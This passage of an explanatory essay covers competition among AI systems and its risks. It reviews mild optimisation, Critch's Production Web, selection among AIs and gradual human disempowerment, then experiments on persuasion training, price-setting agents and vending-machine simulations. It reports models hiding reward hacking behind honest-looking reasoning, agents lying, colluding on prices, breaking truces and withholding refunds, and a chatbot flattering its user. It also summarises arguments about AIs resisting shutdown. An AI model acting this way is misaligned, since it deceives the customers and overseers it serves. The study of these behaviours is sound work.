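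This limits the danger. If an ordinary plan has a probability *h* of causing a catastrophe, the quantiliser's plan has a probability of at most *h* / *q*, even if every catastrophic plan scores highly. The employer who picked at random from the top 1 per cent of candidates was using a quantiliser. One candidate in 10,000 had cheated, so the chance of hiring a cheat was at most 1 in 100. A smaller *q* raises the limit, and when *q* is 1 in 10,000 the limit reaches 100 per cent and offers no protection.

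The ceiling applies to a single decision. If each choice carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, 10,000 such choices carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The ordinary plans also have to be safe already. And a quantiliser can't do much that people would never have thought of, which rules out much of what makes superintelligence attractive, including the unknown cures that Bostrom's patients are waiting for.

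Developers already use a related technique in training, a "KL penalty" that reduces a model's reward as its behaviour moves away from where it started. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which openly available models learned to cheat on their tasks. Models trained with the penalty still cheated, while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, but the cheating led to less misbehaviour of other kinds than it did in models trained without the penalty. The penalty apparently limited the spread of misbehaviour and made the cheating harder to see, so a model that stays close to familiar behaviour can still be unsafe.

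### Whether mild optimisers survive competition

A mild optimiser gives up some of its score by design, so a customer who sees only the scores will buy a maximiser instead. If the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve, a mild optimiser that picks at random from the top 1 per cent will score on average about 2.7 standard deviations above a typical plan, while a maximiser that picks the best of a million will score about 4.9 above it.

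Whether customers regret this depends on who suffers when the proxy fails. An employer who hires a cheat is left with a useless employee, and will soon learn to distrust perfect scores. A bank whose trading software takes absurd risks loses its own money. Customers like these have reason to prefer a milder AI, so competition may even encourage mildness. But if an AI raises a factory's output by poisoning a river, the owner profits from the harm done to the neighbours who drink the water. Because that harm is an externality, a factory with a milder AI loses business to its rivals, just as a fish farm that pays for a filter does.

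The remedy for the fish farmers was an enforced rule, and governments could similarly require mild optimisation. Inspectors would find this much harder to check than a filter, because they can't easily see how hard a machine is searching for high scores. Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce but crude, because a cautious system can run on a large computer and a skilled owner can do a great deal of harm with a small one.

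A singleton could stay mild for ever because it would have no rivals, an advantage that no company in a competitive market has. But it would first have to beat rivals that optimised harder, unless all developers had agreed to hold back. Mildness also suits an AI that only enforces a few rules better than it suits Alexander's Gardener, which is supposed to optimise the entire universe.

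## How economic competition could make AI the cause of human disempowerment

Limiting how hard a machine pursues its goal would make it less likely to seize power, but people could also lose control of the world without any machine seizing it. Companies and governments might hand one job after another to AI because it does each one better or more cheaply. Even if every AI did roughly what its owner asked, people could end up unable to steer the economy or make a living from it.

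### Companies that trade without people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described this danger in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Persuading everyone to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, applies it to markets. He thinks a market's structure, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, can explain a disaster better than the choices of particular firms.

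Critch's main story, the Production Web, begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Soon it can do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with each other. Some supply materials or power and others use robots to build almost anything, so together they no longer need to buy from companies run by people. One of them develops software that does engineers' work, including improving the management software, and within a few years most of these companies have pensioned off their entire staff.

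For a while people live well, because goods are very cheap. But the companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the records of who paid whom. Directors can't tell whether their companies still serve people or only keep them content. Courts can't help much, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices. When people realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

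Critch changes the details to show that they matter little. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules too or lose influence. Humanity dies out in each version. Critch therefore wants researchers to reduce competitive pressure as well as to build AIs that care about human survival.

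The early steps are easy to believe, since companies already buy software that saves them money. The step from cheap goods to a shortage of oxygen needs more explanation, because the companies in the story start out with human owners, who need oxygen themselves.

### Whether aligned AIs would protect their owners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection in an exchange with Critch. He agreed that people would handle many dangers better if they could more often reach deals that benefit everyone, and that AI researchers could usefully work on this. But he thought Critch's stories ended badly because the AIs in them weren't aligned with their owners. Shareholders don't want production for its own sake. If air were running short, an AI that served them would work as hard to protect it as it had to build factories, and would have warned them long before.

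Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined a board that regularly checks the decisions of an automated chief executive. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors hold fewer and fewer. The AI warns that it will serve them less well, but they tell it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would slow down too, but they fail to agree, and competition law might stop them from trying. Small imperfections also add up over thousands of decisions, as they would with a quantiliser.

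Christiano answered that an AI that keeps directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a central example of misalignment. The two disagree partly about how to define misalignment, but the definition affects what researchers should do. Christiano would have them make AIs more faithful, so that owners lose less by moving fast. Critch expects companies to fund that work anyway, but only until their AIs are reliable enough to compete. He would have new researchers work on bargaining between companies and countries.

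They also disagree about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thinks it costs so little that a company or country paying for it would barely fall behind. Suppose everyone earns the same return on their wealth and saves 99 per cent of it on average, while one owner saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the world economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction saved, the share falls by just under a third. The table applies the same calculation to owners who save less.

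| Fraction of returns saved | Owner's wealth multiplies by | Share of world wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900 | 69% |
| 80% | 1,700 | 17% |
| 50% | 105 | 1% |
| 25% | 10 | 0.1% |

All these owners become far richer, which supports Christiano. But if the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, the owner in the bottom row can afford only a thousandth as much land as before. Christiano put the world's actual savings rate at about 25 per cent, so to keep their share of total wealth, most people would have to save much more or tax those who do.

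Another participant in the exchange thought governments would step in. A handful of countries control most of the world's economy and the AI industry, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than survival. Aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. He accepted that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks.

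These replies are convincing if someone works out how to make an AI serve its owner faithfully. Even then, an owner's interests can differ from their company's. One reader pointed out that companies usually aim to raise their share price, which can harm a shareholder who lives next to the factory. Critch has grown more pessimistic since 2021, when he put the chance of extinction this century through this kind of race at 10 per cent or more. By 2024 he thought there was a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, most likely after a handover in the 2030s.

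### Natural selection among machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion through evolution. Dan Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which mentions genes:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** each generation resembles the one before.
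- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI meets all three conditions for natural selection. Companies use different models and give them different instructions, developers reuse designs and data from earlier models, and customers adopt some products and abandon others. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers. Google's Chrome spread while Microsoft's Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built its next browser on the same technology as Chrome.

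The three conditions show that AIs will evolve, but not in which direction. Hendrycks expects them to become selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread them at others' expense, whether or not they intend harm. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it should usually make more money, and other companies will copy it. An AI that talks its owner out of switching it off will also last longer, and one that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Kind AIs would not be enough to protect people if selfish ones kept replacing them.

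The mathematics behind this is an equation by the geneticist George Price, which in one common form is:

*w̄*Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* measures a trait, such as cutting corners, and *w* is how many copies each AI leaves. A bar means an average, and Δ means a change from one generation to the next. The first term on the right is selection, which is positive if AIs that cut corners leave more copies. The second is the change in the trait between an AI and its successors, which is negative if developers correct the corner-cutting.

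Suppose 10 per cent of AI agents cut corners, and in each round companies copy them 20 per cent more often than honest ones. If nobody intervenes, corner-cutters make up 90 per cent of agents after about 24 rounds. If inspectors catch and retrain 5 per cent of corner-cutters each round, their share settles at 70 per cent. Catching 10 per cent lowers that share to 40 per cent, and catching more than about 17 per cent eliminates them. So people can leave some selection pressure in place if they correct faults faster than the faults spread. But inspection also favours agents that hide their faults, much as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to mention its shortcuts less often.

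In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that when people direct it, it is less like the process that made animals selfish. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI to dogs, which people bred to be friendly and obedient. He expects even a fierce race to favour AIs that people find helpful. But when he restates the case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he calls natural selection a proven source of selfish creatures, in computers as well as in nature.

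Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that living things have values because they must work constantly to stay alive. A language model takes its goals from the people whose requests it answers, so Heylighen concludes that it has no drive of its own to survive or dominate.

The comparison with dogs is strongest against Hendrycks's argument where customers would themselves suffer from a bad choice, as with mild optimisation. But a guard dog devoted to its owner can still bite the postman, and an obedient AI can still break the law for its owner's benefit. Breeders can also choose badly. They gave some dogs the flat faces that buyers liked, and many of those dogs struggle to breathe. And an AI doesn't need a survival instinct to misbehave. OpenAI's o3 cheated at chess because its testers had asked it to win.

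Breeders also controlled which dogs had puppies. Hendrycks's worst outcome comes later, when AIs design their own successors and people no longer choose between them. He accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on, so his conclusion holds only if that coordination fails.

### An economy that can do without workers

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument that doesn't assume AI is selfish. They observe that economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. AI could remove that need, and nobody knows how well voting, striking and consumer choice would protect people on their own. This extends the problem of Alexander's coffee-picking robot from one plantation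 to a whole society.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies have to hire people and please them as customers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left more complex work to people. AI might do that work too. Companies can copy it instead of training it for years, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage. If young people expect AI to take a job, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. Wages might even rise while machines still need human help, then collapse shortly before they stop needing it, so good wages early on would be weak evidence that workers are safe.

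Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI companies outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined the second possibility in 2018. As Kulveit and colleagues describe this work, machines that replace workers and multiply quickly could bring back the conditions Thomas Malthus described, in which population grows until most people can barely feed themselves. Suppose a worker needs $20 a day for food and rent. If a machine can do the same work for $5 of electricity, no employer will pay the worker more than $5. In Malthus's account, hunger eventually reduces the number of workers and wages recover. But if the machines keep multiplying, wages stay low,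 and the price of food may rise as data centres and solar panels take over farmland.

Part-ownership or taxes could still give people an income, as on Alexander's plantation, but Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people might become too weak to defend their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who lost power to industrialists although they began with most of the wealth. But many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations because courts kept protecting their estates. Their history suggests that people would be more likely to lose relative power than to starve, provided the courts remain accountable to them.

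### Culture and the state

Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas and customs have until now needed human hosts. Kulveit and colleagues treat them as competing to spread, and harmful ones often succeed. But an ideology that killed all its followers would die with them. If AIs can create, share and act on ideas among themselves, that limit disappears. AI also speeds up the competition, so people have less time to learn which ideas are dangerous.

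A minor example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Articles about it became training material for later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread between models without any company intending it.

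People might welcome much of the change. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and AI could help artists produce more than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than before but have little influence over the countries around them.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which is partly why many of them provided schools and extended the vote. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, every state could become more like these. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, whereas automated weapons might not, and AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they began. If AI systems wrote and interpreted laws, the laws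 might become too complicated for anyone to follow without AI help.

The argument about governments has some gaps. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments treat them generously because they vote. Norway became a democracy before it grew rich from oil, and its democracy is still healthy. So institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Neither case is a full test, though, because Norway still needs its people to work and serve in the army, and pensioners have children and grandchildren who work.

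### How each loss causes the others

People who lost influence in one area might hope to recover it through another, for example by voting for a government that would protect their incomes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can also influence each other in harmful ways. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both governments and public attitudes. As companies automated, they would have more money to spend on lobbying and on making automation popular, which would help them automate further.

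A remedy for one part of the problem can also make another part worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people don't starve, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the state regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what its critics may publish. Giving voters more direct power would protect them from the state, but it would also make government more vulnerable to AI-made culture that changes what voters want.

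All of this could happen without a conspiracy, because companies lobby against rules that would cost them money and countries adopt AI to keep up with their rivals. Aligning each AI with its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners' incentives push them to replace people. This argument answers Christiano better than the Production Web does, since it explains how AIs that faithfully serve their owners could harm people who own very little. It doesn't explain why the owners themselves would lose control.

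Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the danger, for instance by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major business decisions it makes. Governments could require human approval for critical decisions and tax AI revenue to pay for human work. People could also have AI delegates to argue for their interests. But the more a limit costs, the more companies will try to avoid it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind. They therefore regard such limits as mostly temporary and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping human disempowerment.

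### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences finds it unlikely that societies would slide into disempowerment with so little opposition. He objects that the feedback in these scenarios always makes problems worse and never corrects them. He calls this technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

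Jedlička can draw on many historical examples of resistance. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Film and television writers in the United States went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier generations of displaced workers. Some people will also resist because they dislike having machines restrict their choices. Others will form attachments to AI companions or earn their living from AI, and Jedlička expects serious conflict between them and those who resist.

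The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps tighter control over companies. Jedlička therefore expects AI to lead to different futures in different countries rather than one worldwide decline.

Jedlička's most original idea is that people may react to superintelligence before it arrives. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which makes it fail. A prediction of superintelligence could have the opposite effect, by frightening people into preventing it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which such expectations become strong enough to redirect AI development.

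The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts at correction and explain why these might backfire. But they say little about strikes, protest movements or revolts, except that an automated police force could suppress them. Jedlička is right that a forecast covering decades of mass unemployment should include more politics.

Resistance doesn't always work. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. The film writers won concessions because studios still needed scripts. A strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers, so resistance is most likely to succeed early, while people still have work to withhold. Differences between countries could also hurt the cautious ones, as in the version of the Production Web where strict rules drive business elsewhere.

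Jedlička acknowledges that governments might crush an uprising and become more secure than before, and that disempowerment could continue for years before a sudden revolt. He doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is. His examples make a smooth decline seem less likely, but they don't show that people would win.

### Whether competition makes alignment impossible

An anonymous essay from 2025 rejects all these uncertainties. A. Nobody, in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, predicts that competition will certainly produce an AI that nobody can control, and that it will destroy or enslave humanity. The argument has five main steps:

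1. Safety measures make an AI less competitive, so reckless companies beat careful ones.
2. No ban can work, because companies and governments will cheat.
3. An AI that can improve itself will eventually rewrite whatever goals people gave it.
4. It will try to survive, because it can't finish a task if somebody switches it off.
5. People will always be a threat to it, so even a benevolent AI will have to eliminate or control them.

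The first step is often true, especially when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. But some safety measures make an AI more useful, since few businesses want an agent that deletes their files. Companies also accept some loss of performance under public pressure. One reader gave the example of chatbots that refuse to write offensive material that some users want.

The second step assumes that a treaty is worthless if somebody might break it. The essay supports this by claiming that anyone with enough computing power could build such an AI in a basement. For now, the most advanced systems need data centres too large to hide easily. Even a ban that only delayed cheats by ten years would give researchers that time to make AI safer.

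The third and fourth steps conflict. An AI would try to survive because being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal. Having that goal rewritten would stop it too, so an AI that reasoned this way would protect its goal as well as itself. The AI might still change by accident, or because its makers never gave it quite the goal they intended. This danger is serious but not certain.

The fifth step has a similar flaw. If an AI wants to survive only so that it can help people, killing them all would defeat its purpose. The essay grants that a truly benevolent AI would let people destroy it, but claims that no superintelligence would do so. This assumes that the AI values its own survival above everything else, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. A more plausible concern is that a benevolent AI might take control to protect people, which is similar to the objections to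 Alexander's Gardener.

The author wrote the essay with help from ChatGPT and asked it whether the reasoning held up. ChatGPT found very few flaws and praised the author's intelligence. This was poor evidence that the reasoning was sound, because chatbots often flatter their users. The author sensibly invited readers to find mistakes as well.

One reader objected that the essay proves only that extinction could happen. Several likely steps can lead to an unlikely conclusion. If each of the essay's five steps had a 90 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would be 33 per cent. The author replied that, given enough time, "could" becomes "will", and compared the race to a skyscraper on sand. He or she also argued that even a 10 per cent chance that the essay is right would make it madness to continue,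 which is a much easier claim to defend.

The skyscraper comparison assumes that the race never ends and never becomes much safer. If the race carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year but a treaty ended it after 20 years, humanity would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving it.

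## Experiments on AI systems rewarded for winning in markets

Researchers can test whether rewarding an AI for beating its rivals makes it behave worse, though they can't safely test whether an AI race would end in extinction. In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's term for the problem, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. The models became more persuasive, and most kinds of harmful content became more common.

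### Training a model to please an audience

El and Zou trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Each has about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and posts about real news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people with different life stories, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In another method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons.

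The trained models then wrote messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, with instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content. The table shows the percentage it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
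| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 of 1,024 posts (1.66 per cent) to about 49 (4.79 per cent). Some of the falsehoods were small. For example, a trained model wrote that 80 people had died in a bombing, when a news article had reported at least 78 deaths. In a sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

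On social media, the trained Qwen won 57.5 per cent of its contests against the untrained version. The gains in the other tasks were smaller, and the paper's summary makes them hard to interpret. It reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales, but this means that a trained model's pitch won 56.3 per cent of comparisons, not that it would sell 6.3 per cent more goods. The summary also pairs Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points in that version of the experiment.

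Some results fit the theory badly. Llama's posts became slightly more popular while disinformation in them fell from 7.78 per cent to 5.53 per cent. When El and Zou trained Qwen without text feedback, misrepresentation rose from 0.91 per cent to 1.43 per cent of its sales pitches. The trained model won only 50.08 per cent of contests, so the extra dishonesty gained it almost nothing. Perhaps the retraining made the model less careful, regardless of what buyers wanted. Retraining another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help to settle this.

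El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people who had an age, sex, income and education but no life story. On average, populism rose again by 19 per cent and misrepresentation by 18 per cent. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent. Populism is the most debatable of these harms, since El and Zou accept that it can reflect what the public really feels.

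Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent), so the training worked on human buyers as well as simulated ones. GPT-4o flagged lies in fewer than 3 per cent of the trained model's pitches. Even if it missed some, most of the gain probably came from better salesmanship. Goodhart's law makes some dishonesty unsurprising, because an audience's approval is only a proxy for an honest pitch. But the participants couldn't return the product or leave a bad review, and sellers have a reason not to invent claims that customers can check.

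Companies that provide the models can also refuse to help. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Sellers can also profit at their customers' expense by agreeing not to compete. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple programs set prices by trial and error in a simulated market. The programs learned to charge more than competing sellers normally would, although they couldn't communicate. They also learned to punish any program that undercut the others. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) ran programs of the same kind and forced one to cut its price. Its rival then cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the program that had cut first lost money.

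Those programs often needed long training, which made them impractical for many businesses, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains. A language model can start setting prices immediately. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues put sellers based on DeepSeek's R1 into a simulated market. The sellers could see their own sales and profits but had to work out what customers would pay.

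| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that care about long-term profit | 22% |
| One that cares about long-term profit, one that doesn't | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| A language model and an older learning program | 2–8% |
| Three that care about long-term profit | 36% |
| Four | 11% |
| Five | 3% |

The two long-term sellers explained their high prices by stressing the need to avoid a price war. Most real markets have more than two sellers, with different software and data, so the 22 per cent figure may be unusual outside the laboratory. But variety doesn't always help customers. When one model was larger than the other, it set a high price and the smaller one followed.

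How a company sets up its AI also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most older learning programs end up charging little more than cost in this kind of market. Language models could keep prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round. When two competing models instead saw a summary of their own past profits and revised their plans only every 25 rounds, prices moved towards cost. A regulator who read only the AI's instructions could miss this difference.

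AI sellers can charge high prices without forming a cartel. Tran and Yu copied a market while it was running, made one seller in the copy cut its price, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only one punished the cut. Others charged too much because they misjudged the market. For instance, their prices changed in real terms when Tran and Yu multiplied every sum of money by ten. A law against price-fixing would not address that kind of mistake.

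Tran and Yu also trained a very small model by rewarding it for profit, and what it learned depended on its opponent. It learned to charge roughly the competitive price against copies of itself, but as much as a monopolist against a rival that always copied its last price. When a rival kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of the model trained against the undercutting rival could then sustain a cartel by punishing each other's price cuts. Since the reward was always profit, a profit motive alone doesn't determine whether an AI will compete or collude.

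### A year in the vending machine business

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, AI agents run rival vending machine businesses at the same location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day in fees. The agents can see each other's prices, email each other and trade.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 of these emails, written by 13 leading models. The agents had to run a profitable business, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade dishonesty. An AI judge, working partly from the simulation's records, flagged 12.6 per cent of the emails for a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. All 20 simulations contained flagged emails.

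About 65 per cent of the flagged emails made false claims, and many of these may have been mistakes. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. When an email contained something they could check, they checked at least part of it just before sending only about a fifth of the time. Summaries of the agents' reasoning, where available, confirmed a bad intention in 33 of 218 flagged cases. They also revealed deliberate misrepresentation behind 69 emails that had looked innocent.

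The results on business pressure were mixed. An agent short of stock had 1.58 times the usual odds of sending a flagged email, though this link was weaker when other AI models judged the emails. The odds were 1.65 times as high if the other agent had recently sent it a flagged email. Falling revenue made no detectable difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect. More capable models did not misbehave more.

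Misbehaviour didn't reliably help models win either. In five runs described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing, and it finished behind both rivals. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude and won by charging lower prices, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 out of 12 runs, compared with 4 out of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal, then later considered passing off an agreement as "market stabilization".

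In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs found none of the deception it had seen in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 also earned less than they had. It is hard to tell whether honesty reduced its earnings, because Opus 4.8 also sent money to fraudulent suppliers, which an honest shopkeeper would try to avoid.

A contest in July 2026 was closer. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. Sol broke two truces, paid $655 in refunds and still won. But Sol also persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks and then charged $2.14 itself, according to a TechCrunch account quoted in Reece (2026).

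Opus 5 ignored refund requests in one run partly because it saw no clear penalty. It was right, since complaints to the simulation's management got only an automatic reply. A real shop would have to worry about its reputation and the law. The instructions for an earlier contest included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, an online summary of that company's work for Anthropic.

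The agents sometimes recognised that their world was artificial. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. People who bluff at poker aren't necessarily dishonest in business, so these results may overstate how badly the models would treat real customers. But a model that behaves well only when it believes the customers are real could mistake a real shop for a simulation and treat its customers badly.

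Clear instructions seem to help. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion, and TechRepublic cites a test in which telling models not to coerce others reduced their worst behaviour. But El and Zou told their models to be truthful, and training them to please an audience still made most kinds of harmful content more common.

### Whether AI agents can share

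*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five AI agents fish the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month from a full lake, the fish last indefinitely. If each takes 12, the 40 tons left grow to 80. The next month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake.

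Most of the 15 models tested never kept such a resource going for a full year. The best, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3 per cent of runs across three versions of the problem; the other two involved a shared pasture and a polluted river. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent. They also did better when Piatti and colleagues prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. But adding one selfish newcomer cut GPT-4o's success rate to 33.3 per cent.

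Models have become far more capable since 2024, but not reliably better at sharing. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by it. A longer memory can also make models less cooperative. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one earlier round and 25 per cent when it could see 80. A larger version cooperated every time in that game with either amount of memory, but in a different game the larger version's cooperation fell from 91 per cent with two rounds of memory to less than 2 per cent with 80.

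*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of GovSim in which agents write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. In the harshest setting, the lake can't feed all five agents. They readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing a member, but almost always voted them down. This is a failure if the measure is group survival, though many people would have voted the same way.

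Some models cooperate more than people do. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, a multipolar trap for two players. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play it once. Over repeated rounds, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over several generations, cooperation by OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50.3 per cent to 1.5 per cent, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent to 56.8 per cent. These companies compete for many of the same customers, so competition between developers doesn't push every model towards selfishness.

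How often a model cooperates also depends on its partner. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each cooperated between 52 and 57 per cent of the time overall. On average they cooperated 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with partners that tried to exploit them. This resembles the vending machine emails, where one agent's misbehaviour made another's more likely.

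Cooperation between sellers can be bad for everyone else. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative model in Affonso's games, and Li and colleagues found that its flagged emails were heavily concentrated on proposals to fix prices. Two shops in a price war are playing a prisoner's dilemma in which the cooperative move is to form a cartel. When Sol betrayed its partners by undercutting them by a cent, its customers paid slightly less.

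### From an empty lake to extinction

None of these agents could have killed anyone. GovSim ends when the fish run out, and the vending agents could do little except buy, sell and send messages, so neither simulation meets Kovarik and colleagues' conditions for evaluating the extinction argument.

The experiments are more useful for testing Hendrycks's claim that AIs willing to break rules will make more money and so spread, but they support it only weakly. Harmful content usually increased as El and Zou's models became more persuasive, but GPT-5.5 won without colluding, and Sol won while paying far more in refunds than Opus 5. Customers of both could buy from another machine. A harder test would let the agents raise their profits by harming people who never buy from them, as a factory can harm villagers downwind.

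## What competition has done to the companies that build AI

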